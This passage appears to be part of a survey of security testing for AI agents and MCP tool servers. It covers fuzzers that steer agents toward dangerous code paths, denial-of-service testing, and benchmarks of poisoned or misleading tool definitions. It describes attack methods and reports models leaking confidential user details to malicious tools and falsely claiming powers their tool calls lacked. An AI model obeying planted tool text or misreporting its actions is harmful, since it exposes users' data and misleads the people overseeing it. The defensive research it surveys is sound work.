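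Some flaws leave no trace that ToFu could observe, and these account for roughly a fifth of the servers flagged only by static methods. They include faulty filters and race conditions, where the result depends on the exact timing of two operations. Static analysis is better suited to finding them. But, as Padilla argues, source code can't show how an operator has configured a live server or whether that server enforces access controls. ToFu doesn't show this either, because it tests a fresh copy of each server on the tester's own machine.

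Testing through an agent adds another source of disagreement. VIPER-MCP's code analysis found a possible request forgery in directus-mcp, a server for managing website content, and ToFu found the same flaw by calling the tool directly. VIPER-MCP's agent failed to confirm it because it called the tool with a harmless public address. Yet Sun and colleagues' own list of confirmed vulnerabilities includes a request forgery in the same project. So if an agent fails to confirm a flaw once, that is only weak evidence that the flaw isn't there.

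Larger studies also give reason to distrust raw alerts. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 unique MCP servers and prepared more than 37,000 of them for runtime testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, so the rating hardly helps anyone choose between them. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often contradicted each other.

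Reviews by language models have a similar problem. In *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro used an agent based on Google's Gemini to review the code of about 19,000 MCP servers. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent using the same model kept just over 15,000 of them after removing obvious errors. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining findings to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which upheld only 438 (19%). The gap shows that agreement between two agents built on the same model is poor confirmation, though it doesn't show which model was right.

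Static analysis and model reviews are noisy, but they cover code that a running test can't reach and help testers decide where to look first.

### Is a script runner faulty because it runs scripts?

VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed exploits in 11 of the 273 servers, and ToFu reported nothing for four of them. All four exploits used tools that exist to run code or commands supplied by the caller. One of these tools runs AppleScript, a scripting language for Apple computers. The agent used it to read a system file, which VIPER-MCP's judge accepted as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert.

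Ananto and colleagues hold that a tool that behaves as documented hasn't violated anything. Sun and colleagues agree in principle, since they exclude tools designed for privileged operations, such as running arbitrary commands. The four exploits suggest that VIPER-MCP doesn't apply this exclusion reliably unless a person checks its results.

It may be worth raising the alarm even when a script runner works as documented, because a stranger whose text can steer the agent may be able to run code on the user's machine. But the danger comes from giving that tool to that agent. Stricter checks on the tool's arguments wouldn't help much, because a harmful script can be just as valid as a useful one. The operator would have to restrict what the script can reach or who can trigger it.

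The case is different when a tool is presented as restricting the code it runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-63603* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns a data-analysis server that runs Python scripts through a function called `safe_eval`. Despite its name, the function let scripts use all of Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load other code. INCIBE lists this as command injection, even though the tool is meant to run scripts.

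ToFu makes the same distinction. In its first full run, three of the four candidate command injections came from a check for tools that are supposed to block certain commands but let them through in another form. However, ToFu identifies these restrictions from the tool's description, so it could miss one that appears only in a function's name.

A reviewer can settle many of these disputes by checking the tool's documentation for limits on what it accepts. If there are none, a successful script is evidence about the agent's permissions and should be counted separately from failed input checks. Mixing the two would greatly affect a comparison this small, where script runners account for four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed exploits.

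## Testing whether prompts can drive the model to make dangerous calls

If attackers can't call a flawed tool directly, the flaw endangers an agent's users only if a request or other text leads the model to send the harmful argument. Several research groups have built fuzzers that test for this by running the whole agent and varying what the model reads.

### Why the fault is hard to reach with words

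A fuzzer that works through the agent can't set a tool's arguments itself. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a now-fixed flaw they found in a popular open-source agent. The agent had three search tools. The first searched the web, the second searched a document store, and the third searched the same store after checking the user's permissions. Only the third had the flaw. It ran part of its argument as Python code, but only if the argument contained a certain keyword.

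A request had to clear three hurdles to trigger the flaw:

1. The model had to choose the permission-checking tool over the ordinary search tool, which does nearly the same thing.
2. The model had to copy the right part of the request into the argument.
3. The argument had to contain the keyword, or the program would skip the dangerous line.

Conventional fuzzers are poorly suited to finding prompts that drive a model to make dangerous calls. Changing a few letters of a request usually leaves its meaning intact or turns it into nonsense, and neither makes the model pick a different tool. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) ran American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known byte-level fuzzer, on an agent's tool for several hours, and it produced no inputs that an agent would realistically send.

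Reading the code without running it can also produce false reports and miss real flaws. LLMSmith, an earlier scanner, looks for code paths from functions that users can reach to dangerous operations. On the 20 agents in Liu and colleagues' study, it reported 342 flaws, of which 10 were real. In many of the false reports, users couldn't influence the value that reached the dangerous operation. LLMSmith also missed 25 real flaws, nine of them because agents often look up a tool by name while running, so the source code doesn't show which tool a line will call.

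### How AgentFuzz steers an agent toward a sink

AgentFuzz both reads the agent's code and runs the agent. It works on one sink at a time:

1. **Find the path.** AgentFuzz searches the code for operations on a fixed list, such as running code or querying a database. From each one it traces backwards through the functions that lead to it.
2. **Write a starting request.** Developers usually name components after what they do. A language model reads the names along the path, infers the component's purpose and writes an ordinary request for it. If the path starts at a component named `calculator`, the request asks for a calculation.
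3. **Run and score it.** AgentFuzz records which functions the agent ran and scores how close the request came to the sink.
4. **Revise the best request.** If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request to fit the right one. If the agent chose the right tool but the argument failed a condition in the code, AgentFuzz works out a value that would pass. It then changes only the part of the request that the agent had copied into the argument.
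5. **Check the result.** When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and watches whether that value arrives.

The score in step 3 decides which request AgentFuzz revises next. With the settings from the experiments, it is:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − (0.2*n* + 0.1*m*)

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target path in meaning. *x* is the remaining distance through the program's code to the sink. *n* counts how often AgentFuzz has already selected this request, and *m* counts how often it has selected any request for the same path. Subtracting for earlier selections keeps AgentFuzz from revising one unpromising request forever. A request rated 8 at distance 2, selected once before on a path selected three times, scores 4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75.

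The rating for meaning is there to separate requests that distance can't. In the example above, the web search and the ordinary document search are equally far from the flaw in the code, but a request that triggers the document search needs only a small change in wording to trigger the version that checks permissions.

Meaning and distance have the same weight in the formula, but meaning can add up to 5 points, while distance adds at most 0.5 before the request reaches the sink. Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws with parts of it switched off, and the results suggest that distance contributes little.

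| Version of AgentFuzz | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full version | 34 |
| Ranks requests without the rating for meaning | 27 |
| Picks requests to revise at random | 26 |
| Never revises its starting requests | 25 |
| Uses stock starting requests, not ones written for each path | 19 |

Without the rating for meaning, ranking found only one more flaw than picking at random. The starting requests matter most, since those written from component names found 25 flaws without any revision. A tester with little time could therefore get much of the benefit from a well-chosen first request for each sink.

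### What AgentFuzz found and what it missed

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service and have more than 1,000 GitHub stars each. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each of 828 sinks and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. The paper's abstract and results table report 23 CVE identifiers for these flaws, but a later passage reports 27. The run took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per flaw. Testing each agent used an average of 0.69 million tokens, which cost at most $6.90.

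All 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were correct, which is expected because it reports a flaw only after a test value has reached the sink. The number of flaws it missed is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues calculate that it found 97% of the known flaws (34 of 35), but nearly all of those flaws are known because AgentFuzz found them.

Liu and colleagues got a better indication of what AgentFuzz misses by manually reviewing 83 randomly chosen sinks that it had not reported. Users couldn't influence 78 of them, four had effective input checks, and one was vulnerable. If the same share of all unreported sinks were vulnerable, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, but this is a rough guess because the sample contained only one vulnerable sink. Triggering that flaw took two messages, whereas AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single message can trigger. The agent stored text from the first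 message and used it at the sink only while handling the second.

AgentFuzz did much worse in an outside comparison. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues tested it on a different set of 35 known flaws, and it found seven. It couldn't analyse the software behind 23 of the others, mostly LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents rather than finished agents with a web address to send requests to. Of the five flaws it could test for but missed, four involved reading or writing files. The TaintP2X tool, which analyses code without running it, found 27 of the 35, but it raises more false alarms. In a larger scan by He and colleagues, 36 of its 114 reports were wrong.

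### Following data through several tools

AgentFuzz aims at a single component. ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for flaws that appear only when data passes from one tool to another. Their example from the first section, in which a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, involves four tools:

| Tool | What it receives | What it produces | How the next tool gets it |
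|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The user's topic | A web address | The model passes it on |
| Download | The web address | The text of a file | The model passes it on |
| Write | The text and a file path | A saved script | The next tool reads it from disk |
| Run | The file path | Whatever the script does | – |

The last tool receives only a file path as its argument, and the path may look harmless. The danger is in the file's contents, which came from a web page two steps earlier.

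ChainFuzzer finds such chains by working backwards from sink tools, whose inputs can influence a dangerous operation. A tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply a sink tool's inputs. It links two tools if a field that one returns fits a parameter of the other, or if one saves data that the other can later read.

These rules produce many impractical links because so many tools accept and return strings. For example, a tool that summarises documents could feed one that creates a database index, but no realistic task would combine them. A language model removes such chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that 183 had only correct links.

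ChainFuzzer must then get the agent to follow the chain. It first sends a request that sets out the steps, then records what the agent does. The agent may skip a step, supply a file's text where a tool expects its path, or stop to ask for permission. ChainFuzzer finds where the run departed from the plan, edits the part of the request that caused the departure, and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.

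Wu and colleagues measured the effect of revising the requests on the same 200 chains, with ten runs of each. The agent completed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the starting requests and in 95.45% with the revised ones. Without the revisions, ChainFuzzer would have found 96 flaws instead of 365, and most of the flaws would have looked unreachable because the first request was poorly worded.

Five successes in a row are reasonable evidence that a request works reliably, but not proof. A request that works 80% of the time would pass this check about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The separate measurement over ten runs is therefore more informative than the number of requests that passed.

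The 95% figure also doesn't estimate how often the chain would occur in ordinary use. ChainFuzzer's requests spell out the steps, while a real user might ask for a patch and leave the rest to the agent. The difference matters most when the attacker controls only a web page and depends on someone else to make a suitable request.

### What ChainFuzzer found

ChainFuzzer tested 20 agents that had 998 tools between them, including 199 sink tools. It built 2,388 candidate chains and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. The table shows how the hostile test value entered.

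| What the flaw allows | Through the user's message | Through outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Running system commands | 82 | 39 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 |
| Contacting an address that should be off limits | 44 | 53 |
| Altering a database query | 29 | 16 |
| Running code through a page template | 17 | 6 |
| **Total** | **225** | **140** |

Outside content was the more common route only for forbidden addresses. Wu and colleagues point out that agents often take addresses from the pages they retrieve, whereas commands and code more often follow from the user's request.

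Fixing the 365 flaws probably takes fewer than 365 separate repairs. There are only 199 sink tools, so at least 166 of the flaws must end at a tool already counted for another flaw. A single check in that tool might block several chains at once.

Whether some of the findings are flaws may also depend on what the tool is for. Commands and program code account for 200 of the 365 flaws, and agents often have a tool whose purpose is to run code. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 involve such a tool. They also require less proof for commands, where the test value only has to influence the command. The other four types require a further sign, such as extra rows from a database or a request to an internal address.

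Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of these flaws. This conclusion is convincing for tests run through the agent. A test that calls the last tool directly, with its own argument, might still reveal a missing check in that tool, but it wouldn't show how a stranger's text could reach it.

The study also found that refusals by the model hid many tool flaws from simple tests.

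### Failures that need no attacker

An agent can also make a bad call because a tool's documentation misled it. Milev and colleagues' ToolFuzz looks for documentation that leaves out something the model needs, describes the tool too narrowly, or is wrong.

In one case, a user asked for cancer papers from 2020 and the agent returned one from 2024. The agent had put "2020" among its search terms, but PubMed, the medical database it was searching, needs a special format for dates, which the tool's description didn't mention. The call matched the schema and the tool raised no error.

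ToolFuzz tests separately for two kinds of failure. To find crashes, it calls the tool directly until a call causes an error, then has a language model write a natural request containing the value responsible. It reports the request only if the agent also triggers the error. One map tool, for example, rejected queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description didn't mention.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because ToolFuzz has no list of correct ones. It therefore sends the agent the same question in several wordings. In one test, the map tool returned no results for "grocery store" near San Jose but ten for "supermarket". ToolFuzz reports a failure only if the agent sends different arguments for equivalent questions, the tool returns different results, and the final answer doesn't resemble one that a language model predicts.

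Even so, many of the reports are wrong. Milev and colleagues checked them by hand and calculated the false-discovery rate, the share of reports that are false:

FDR = false reports / all reports = 534 / 1,156 ≈ 46%

Two simpler methods, in which a language model wrote the test questions and judged the answers, had false-report rates of 92% and 91%. ToolFuzz does much better, but developers still have to discard nearly half of its reports. The other 622 reports represent fewer than 622 separate faults, because ToolFuzz counts each question and asks many that mean the same thing. The crash results don't have this problem with false reports, because an error either occurs or doesn't.

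These rates come from tests on tools for LangChain and may not hold elsewhere. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026), which examines 14 collections of agent tools, notes that the information in tool documentation can differ substantially from one collection to another.

### Using up the machine's resources

A request can do harm even if every value in it is harmless. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues describe an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Its developers had limited each download to 30 seconds, which allows roughly 300 MB, and each conversation to about ten messages. But the agent never deleted the files, so a user who kept opening new conversations could fill the disk. A thousand such downloads would take up about 300 GB.

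Whether a limit works therefore depends on how long the agent keeps stored data. Luo and colleagues distinguish data that the agent releases after one reply, data it keeps until the conversation ends, and data it never releases. Their fuzzer, AgentDoS, analyzes the code to determine which of these applies, and was right in 95.2% of cases. If the agent keeps the data until the conversation ends, AgentDoS sends all its requests in one conversation. Otherwise, it starts a new conversation for each request.

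The measurement also changes. For data that the agent releases after one reply, AgentDoS measures the peak:

*R* = 100 × (highest use during the request − use before it) / total capacity

For the other two kinds, it replaces the peak with the amount still in use after the request. Suppose a server has 16 GB of memory, with 4 GB in use before a request, 12 GB at the peak and 4 GB afterwards. The peak measure gives 50, and the measure taken after the request gives 0. The request uses a lot of memory but releases all of it, so repeating it one conversation at a time wouldn't gradually fill the memory and make the server fail.

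AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents, and 15 have received CVE identifiers. It counts a failure when the agent stops responding, which is as clear a sign as a crash in conventional fuzzing. AgentFuzz detected only 7.9% of the flaws in Luo and colleagues' test set. Its requests could activate the right component, but its scoring does not reward requests for using more memory or disk space. An agent may therefore be easy to overload even if a search finds no injection flaws in it.

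*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) makes its test agents openly available but, according to its data page, shares AgentDoS only with researchers who pass a review. This is a reasonable precaution because AgentDoS disables working software, but it makes it harder for others to repeat the experiment and check the results.

### Do models invent parameters?

All these fuzzers look at parameters listed in the tool's documentation. A server may accept others that its schema doesn't mention, and a model might guess them. For example, a file tool could have an undocumented `delete` option. Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models guess such parameters in *HALLPERM*, using six invented tools. Five had risky hidden parameters, and the sixth, a weather tool, had none and served as a control. They gave 16 models four differently worded requests for each tool under two system prompts, for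 768 cases in total. The requests for the five risky tools called for something that only a hidden parameter could do.

The models supplied a risky hidden parameter in six of 768 cases (0.78%). Excluding the weather tool, where this couldn't happen, raises the rate only to 0.94%. All six cases came from three small open models and involved only the file tool and a messaging tool. Testers can therefore focus mostly on documented parameters, at least when the agent uses a larger model.

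In 65.95% of cases, however, the text of the model's response claimed or implied a power that the tool's schema didn't grant. For example, when a user asked Llama-3.1-8B to run code outside its sandbox, the model sent only the documented `code` argument. It then wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox, though nothing in the call could make that happen.

No tool ran, so the 66% figure is not a rate of dangerous actions. The users' requests also often asked for the risky act explicitly, so some responses may simply have repeated the request. One of the two system prompts told the model to try its best if the tool lacked a needed capability. That prompt can't explain the whole result, because the rate was slightly higher (67.3% against 64.6%) under the other prompt, which told the model to use only listed parameters and to inform the user if they weren't enough.

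The stricter prompt also seemed to reduce the use of hidden parameters, from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with 384 cases per prompt this is a difference of about one case and could easily be chance. Alam and colleagues ran each case only once. They identified risky statements with a keyword search followed by a language model's classification. This method agreed well with human labels on 100 examples but could still misclassify some responses.

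For a tester, an alarming explanation is therefore no better evidence of what a call did than an unremarkable reply.

### Testing through the agent or testing tools directly

The main advantage of testing through the agent is realism. A successful test shows a complete route from input an attacker can write to a harmful operation, and it gives the developer a request that reproduces the problem. ToFu, from Ananto and colleagues, can't show such a route. ChainFuzzer's step-by-step requests show that this realism has limits, but an operator deciding what to fix first will still learn more from a complete route than from a list of unsafe arguments.

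Such realistic testing is slow. ChainFuzzer made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about 58 a minute, while ToFu typically makes about 2,600 calls to a tool in one minute. ChainFuzzer also used about six million tokens per agent. Someone has to set up each agent first, and Liu and colleagues added AgentFuzz's recording code to each of their 20 agents by hand. A comparison by He and colleagues suggests that this preparation often determines what a fuzzer can test more than the search does.

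Testing through the agent also misses flaws because the model may replace a hostile argument, as it did in the experiments with VIPER-MCP. Gaps in the list of sinks matter just as much. ChainFuzzer's list covers commands, code, network requests, templates and databases, but not ordinary file access, so ChainFuzzer doesn't look for path traversal, the largest group of serious flaws that ToFu found.

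Results also depend on the model inside the agent. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o with its randomness set to the minimum, which makes a test easier to repeat but less like a product that runs with other settings. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.1. Developers have since moved to newer models, which may choose different tools for the same request or refuse different requests. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to repeat the test through the agent, even if the tools are the same. The direct test doesn't need repeating, because changing the model doesn't add a missing check to a tool's code.

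## Testing how agents respond to misleading tool definitions

A new model and a new tool definition are both reasons to repeat a test through the agent. The agent relies only on the definition to decide whether and how to call a tool, so a misleading definition can cause harm even if every tool's code is sound.

### Why a definition acts as an instruction

A language model may follow any sentence in a tool definition, whereas a program that reads a configuration file recognises only a fixed set of options. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the model also reads a tool's description as trusted context. Yet developers tend to treat tool definitions as configuration that loads when they install a server and needs no further attention.

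Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, describe the choice of a tool as:

*t*\* = arg max *S*(*q*, *O*, *P*, Meta(*t*)), over all available tools *t*

Here *q* is the user's request, *O* is what the agent has observed so far, *P* is the system prompt, and Meta(*t*) is the tool's name, description and parameter schema. *S* is the model's inclination to call the tool, and the agent calls the tool with the highest *S*. A supplier can't change the request or the system prompt, but it writes Meta(*t*) for its own tools.

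In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) traced the path of a tool description through eleven agent frameworks, the software that sits between the tool's supplier and the model. All eleven passed the description to the model without checking its content. When the researchers reported this to LangChain, it replied that its library is supposed to pass on the information exactly as the server supplies it.

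### Three effects to test for

A misleading definition can affect an agent in three ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Effect | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong tool | It prefers a newly added tool to an established one that does the same job | How often it calls each tool |
| The agent fills in parameters it should not | It gives a search tool the user's phone number | Every argument, including those the task doesn't need |
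| The agent changes its behaviour with other tools | A definition on one server changes who receives an email sent through another | All calls to other tools, with and without the definition |

When a misleading tool definition changes how an agent uses other tools, the effect is the easiest to miss, because the misleading tool may never run. *MindGuard* (2025) distinguishes calls that have nothing to do with the user's request from calls to the right tool with altered arguments. Altered arguments are harder to spot in a log because the log shows the tool the user would expect.

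### How MCP Security Bench divides the attacks

The broadest published test of these effects is *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They collected 304 working tools and altered them to make 405 attack tools, which they combined with 65 user tasks and six harmful goals, such as changing a phone number in a file or stopping a running program. They ran the resulting 2,000 test instances on agents built with ten models.

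The benchmark sorts attacks by the stage of tool use at which they act: planning, calling the tool, or handling its response. Five of its 12 attack types use one method, and the other seven combine two.

| Stage | What the attacker alters | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Name, to resemble a legitimate tool's | 14.6%, combined with a false error message |
| Planning | Description, to promote the tool over its rivals | 30.4% to 42.5%, in three combinations |
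| Planning | Description, to include an instruction | 20.2% |
| Calling | Parameters, to request information the task doesn't need | 76.5% |
| Response | Tool output or retrieved content | 20.0% to 45.7%, for three methods used alone |

After most attacks, a program checks whether the attack succeeded by inspecting the files and processes. For the parameter attacks, it inspects the log of tool calls. Across all attack types and models, attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time.

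Zhang and colleagues also measure the share of user tasks that the agent completes under attack (PUA) and combine it with the attack success rate (ASR) in a single score:

Net Resilient Performance = PUA × (1 − ASR)

GPT-5 completed 84.33% of tasks, and 37.17% of attacks against it succeeded, so its combined score was 0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717) ≈ 53%, the highest of the ten models. But the combined score can hide large differences in security. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini had similar scores, 27% and 30%, although attacks succeeded about three times as often against GPT-4o-mini (58.6% versus 19.7%). The scores were close because GPT-4o-mini completed about twice as many tasks. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the task completion rate and the attack success rate.

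### When the agent chooses the wrong tool

MCP Security Bench pairs each misleading name or promotional description with a second attack that does the damage, so it never scores the choice of tool by itself. The success rate depends heavily on the pairing. Against GPT-5, promotional descriptions succeeded 0% of the time when the tool's output impersonated the user, but 86.25% of the time when the tool requested an unnecessary parameter. GPT-5 evidently chose the promoted tool often and then ignored its output, so the 0% does not mean that promotion had no effect.

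Mo and colleagues measured selection directly, as the share of requests for which the agent chose a given tool. They tested four models in ten simulated settings, such as portfolio management, with one malicious tool added to the agent's normal set. A language model wrote many versions of the tool's definition, and the researchers kept those that attracted the most calls. The definitions contained no hidden commands for a scanner to detect.

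The agents called the malicious tool in 81% to 95% of cases when the attacker knew the task and the other tools, and in 23% to 83% when the attacker didn't. When the attacker had that knowledge, the agents still completed at least 86% of the tasks, so a user would often see nothing wrong. The malicious tool was called a little less often when the agents reached their tools through MCP, at 81% to 88% with that knowledge and 20% to 75% without it.

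Repeated selection added less than these figures suggest. Simply prompting a model for an appealing definition reached 72% to 90% when the attacker knew the task. The main results also don't include a rate for the same tool with a plain definition, so it is unclear how many calls came from the wording and how many from the tool's relevance to the task.

### When the agent supplies the wrong arguments

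Attacks that add an unnecessary parameter to a tool succeeded 76.5% of the time, the highest rate in MCP Security Bench, but the test is mild. The extra parameter is for the name of the agent's model, which is rarely sensitive, and the attack succeeds if the agent passes the parameter at all. In the paper's example, the parameter has no default value, so leaving it out would violate the schema. The agent also had no clean version of the tool to use instead. When it did, the rate fell to 42.5%, even though the malicious version also included text promoting it. The test is good evidence that agents seldom question a parameter, though it only weakly suggests that they would hand over a password.

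Mo and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave each agent an invented user profile with 11 personal details and a system prompt that marked these as confidential. With a knowledgeable attacker, GPT-4o-mini called the malicious tool in 81.4% of cases and supplied 81.1% of the requested details. The two figures were also within two percentage points for the other three models. Once an agent had chosen the tool, it nearly always supplied the requested details, although the models were somewhat less likely to supply credit card numbers.

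A definition can also lead the agent to supply a wrong value for a parameter that the tool needs. *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMalTool, a system that tests this by rewriting the descriptions of real tools without changing their code. The researchers applied it to 53 tools on three MCP servers, for share trading, WhatsApp messages and files. They tried to make the agent either call the tool with wrong arguments, such as the wrong price for a share order, or misread the tool's results.

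AutoMalTool produced a tool definition that worked on a simulated agent in about 85% of attempts. He et al. then tested a sample of these definitions on Claude Desktop, Cline, Cursor and Windsurf. On average, 34.2% had the intended effect, equivalent to roughly 29% of the original attempts (0.85 × 0.342). The table averages their results over 12 pairings of product and model.

| Server | Wrong arguments | Misread results |
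|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 59% | 35% |
| WhatsApp messages | 61% | 14% |
| Files | 19% | 17% |

He and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make an agent supply wrong arguments than to make it misread results. This holds for trading and messages, but the difference nearly disappears for files. They suggest that models have seen more file operations in training and so rely less on the description. If so, testers should prioritise specialised tools, where the model has less prior knowledge to check the definition against.

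A retest on newer models in 2026 found success rates of 27% to 57%. Each rate comes from only 30 altered servers, so a single case changes it by about three percentage points.

### When a definition changes how the agent uses other tools

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) test poisoned tool definitions that act only through other tools. They took the definitions of 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and added one poisoned definition at a time to the system prompt. They then gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls the model generated. The benchmark has 1,348 cases, although the paper's counts for its three attack patterns add up to 1,497.

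| What the poisoned definition does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changes the arguments of a call the user wanted | 46.7% |
| Adds an unrelated call when the user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do | 36.7% |
| Adds an unrelated call when the user asks for something else | 26.7% |

Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the poisoned text, which gives little assurance that it would resist an attack worded differently.

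Wang and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the agent calls the poisoned tool, because their attacker wants the agent to carry out the attack with legitimate tools. Such calls made up 18.9% of failures. Some may show that the definition influenced the agent, but others may be ordinary behaviour, because in one attack pattern the user asks for exactly what the poisoned tool claims to do. Only a comparison with a harmless definition of the same tool could distinguish these cases.

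Tests that plant text in tool outputs are a poor substitute for tests that use misleading tool definitions. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks from a tool-output benchmark into tool definitions, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell to about 0%, compared with 41.8% for the team's own test cases.

MCPTox stops when the model requests a tool call and runs no tools. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools in their tests, which covered 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%). In 255 of these successful attacks, or 2.8% of the 9,215 runs, a planted secret reached the attacker's server. In most of the others, the agent made the harmful call but nothing left the machine, often because the tool was a dummy. The true rate of leaks therefore probably lies between 2.8%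 and 22.9%, and a reviewer should check whether a paper counts harmful calls or only leaks as success.

The highest rate in this study, 51.9%, was again for an attack on parameters. That rate is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 208 runs, about as many as a single scenario would produce. But the results from MCPTox and the trading and messaging tests are consistent with it, so a tester with little time should start with definitions that alter arguments.

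### What to vary and what to hold constant

The basic test compares runs that differ only in the tool's definition, with the same user request, system prompt, other tools, model and settings. The control is a harmless definition of the same tool, ideally of similar length. If an agent chooses a tool in 80% of runs with a promotional description and in 70% with a plain one, the promotion accounts for only ten percentage points.

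Many published tests lack a control run without poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they ran none, so they can't tell whether an attack or the framework caused a run to break down. He et al. do better by counting only tasks that the agent could complete with the original tool.

Even a careful comparison of clean and poisoned tool definitions fails if the grading depends on which definition the agent was given. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report this mistake in their own experiment, which compared the two kinds of definition in 60 matched sets with everything else fixed. Attacks seemed to succeed only with poisoned definitions, because the grading program could record an attack only when the definition was poisoned. If an agent made the two calls the user had authorised, the program recorded a harmless run under a clean definition and a successful attack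 under a poisoned one.

They propose a simple check. Let *B* be the record of what the agent did, *T*₀ and *T*₁ the labels for the clean and poisoned definitions, and *f* the grading rule. Then:

*f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁)

If swapping a run's label changes the grader's verdict, the verdict reflects the label rather than what the agent did. When Ahmed and Abbas regraded their runs without the labels, 58 apparent attacks turned out to be harmless, leaving three transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. AutoMalTool's internal judge has a similar weakness, because it is told which response came from the poisoned tool.

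A large number of runs can also overstate how much was tested. Ahmed and Abbas had 10,200 runs, but they had switched off the models' randomness, so many runs were exact repeats. Only 180 requests were distinct, and these came from 15 tasks. Repeats are informative when randomness is on. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment twice, and the overall rate moved by 0.1 points, but 6.5% of individual verdicts changed. Retesting one case once is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked.

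After the definition, the model is the most important thing to vary. In the same study, success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. But the framework can matter for a particular model, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups. Testers should use the combination of model and framework they plan to deploy.

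Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Newer results don't support this as a general rule. In the 2026 study, Anthropic's three newest models had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, while Mistral's rate doubled from one generation to the next. The low rates may partly reflect training on published attacks, as Shaikh and Montaruli note, so a low score on a public benchmark doesn't guarantee safety against attacks with new wording.

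### Definitions that change after approval

All of these results describe a definition at one moment, but a supplier can offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) explains that it works because clients typically don't check the full definition again after approval, and nothing prompts the user to reconsider if the tool's name and version stay the same. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's current definition with the one it received earlier.

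Honest suppliers change their descriptions too. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days. These descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, and the tool definitions that models read may change more or less often. Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each description and rechecking the text when the fingerprint changes. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught only about 20% of description changes on servers already in the registry.

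A second test covers definitions that change after approval. The tester approves a harmless definition, replaces it with a misleading one, and checks whether the client detects the change and asks for approval before the model reads the new text. If it doesn't, the tester runs the agent with the new definition and compares its calls with those from the original test. Fingerprints of definitions won't detect a server that changes its code but not its definition, so the tools themselves also need periodic retests. *MCP-38* (2026) also lists this danger.

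### The objection that the supplier must be malicious

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen agent framework describes such servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service.

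The objection has some force when a server runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, because a malicious supplier can put harmful code in the server and has little need to mislead the model. It is much weaker for a remote server, which normally receives only what the agent sends it. A poisoned definition can get the agent to use another supplier's tool to read private files, which the remote server couldn't read by itself.

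Vetting of third-party tools also appears unreliable. He et al. found that MCP marketplaces don't uniformly verify publishers, require signed code or review submitted servers by hand. They cite a public report of a server that posed as a useful tool while getting agents to send out the contents of users' Gmail accounts. Padilla's scan flagged possible tool poisoning on about one in nine of the public servers it tested. Even an honest supplier's tool can be dangerous if an attacker compromises a software component the supplier uses.

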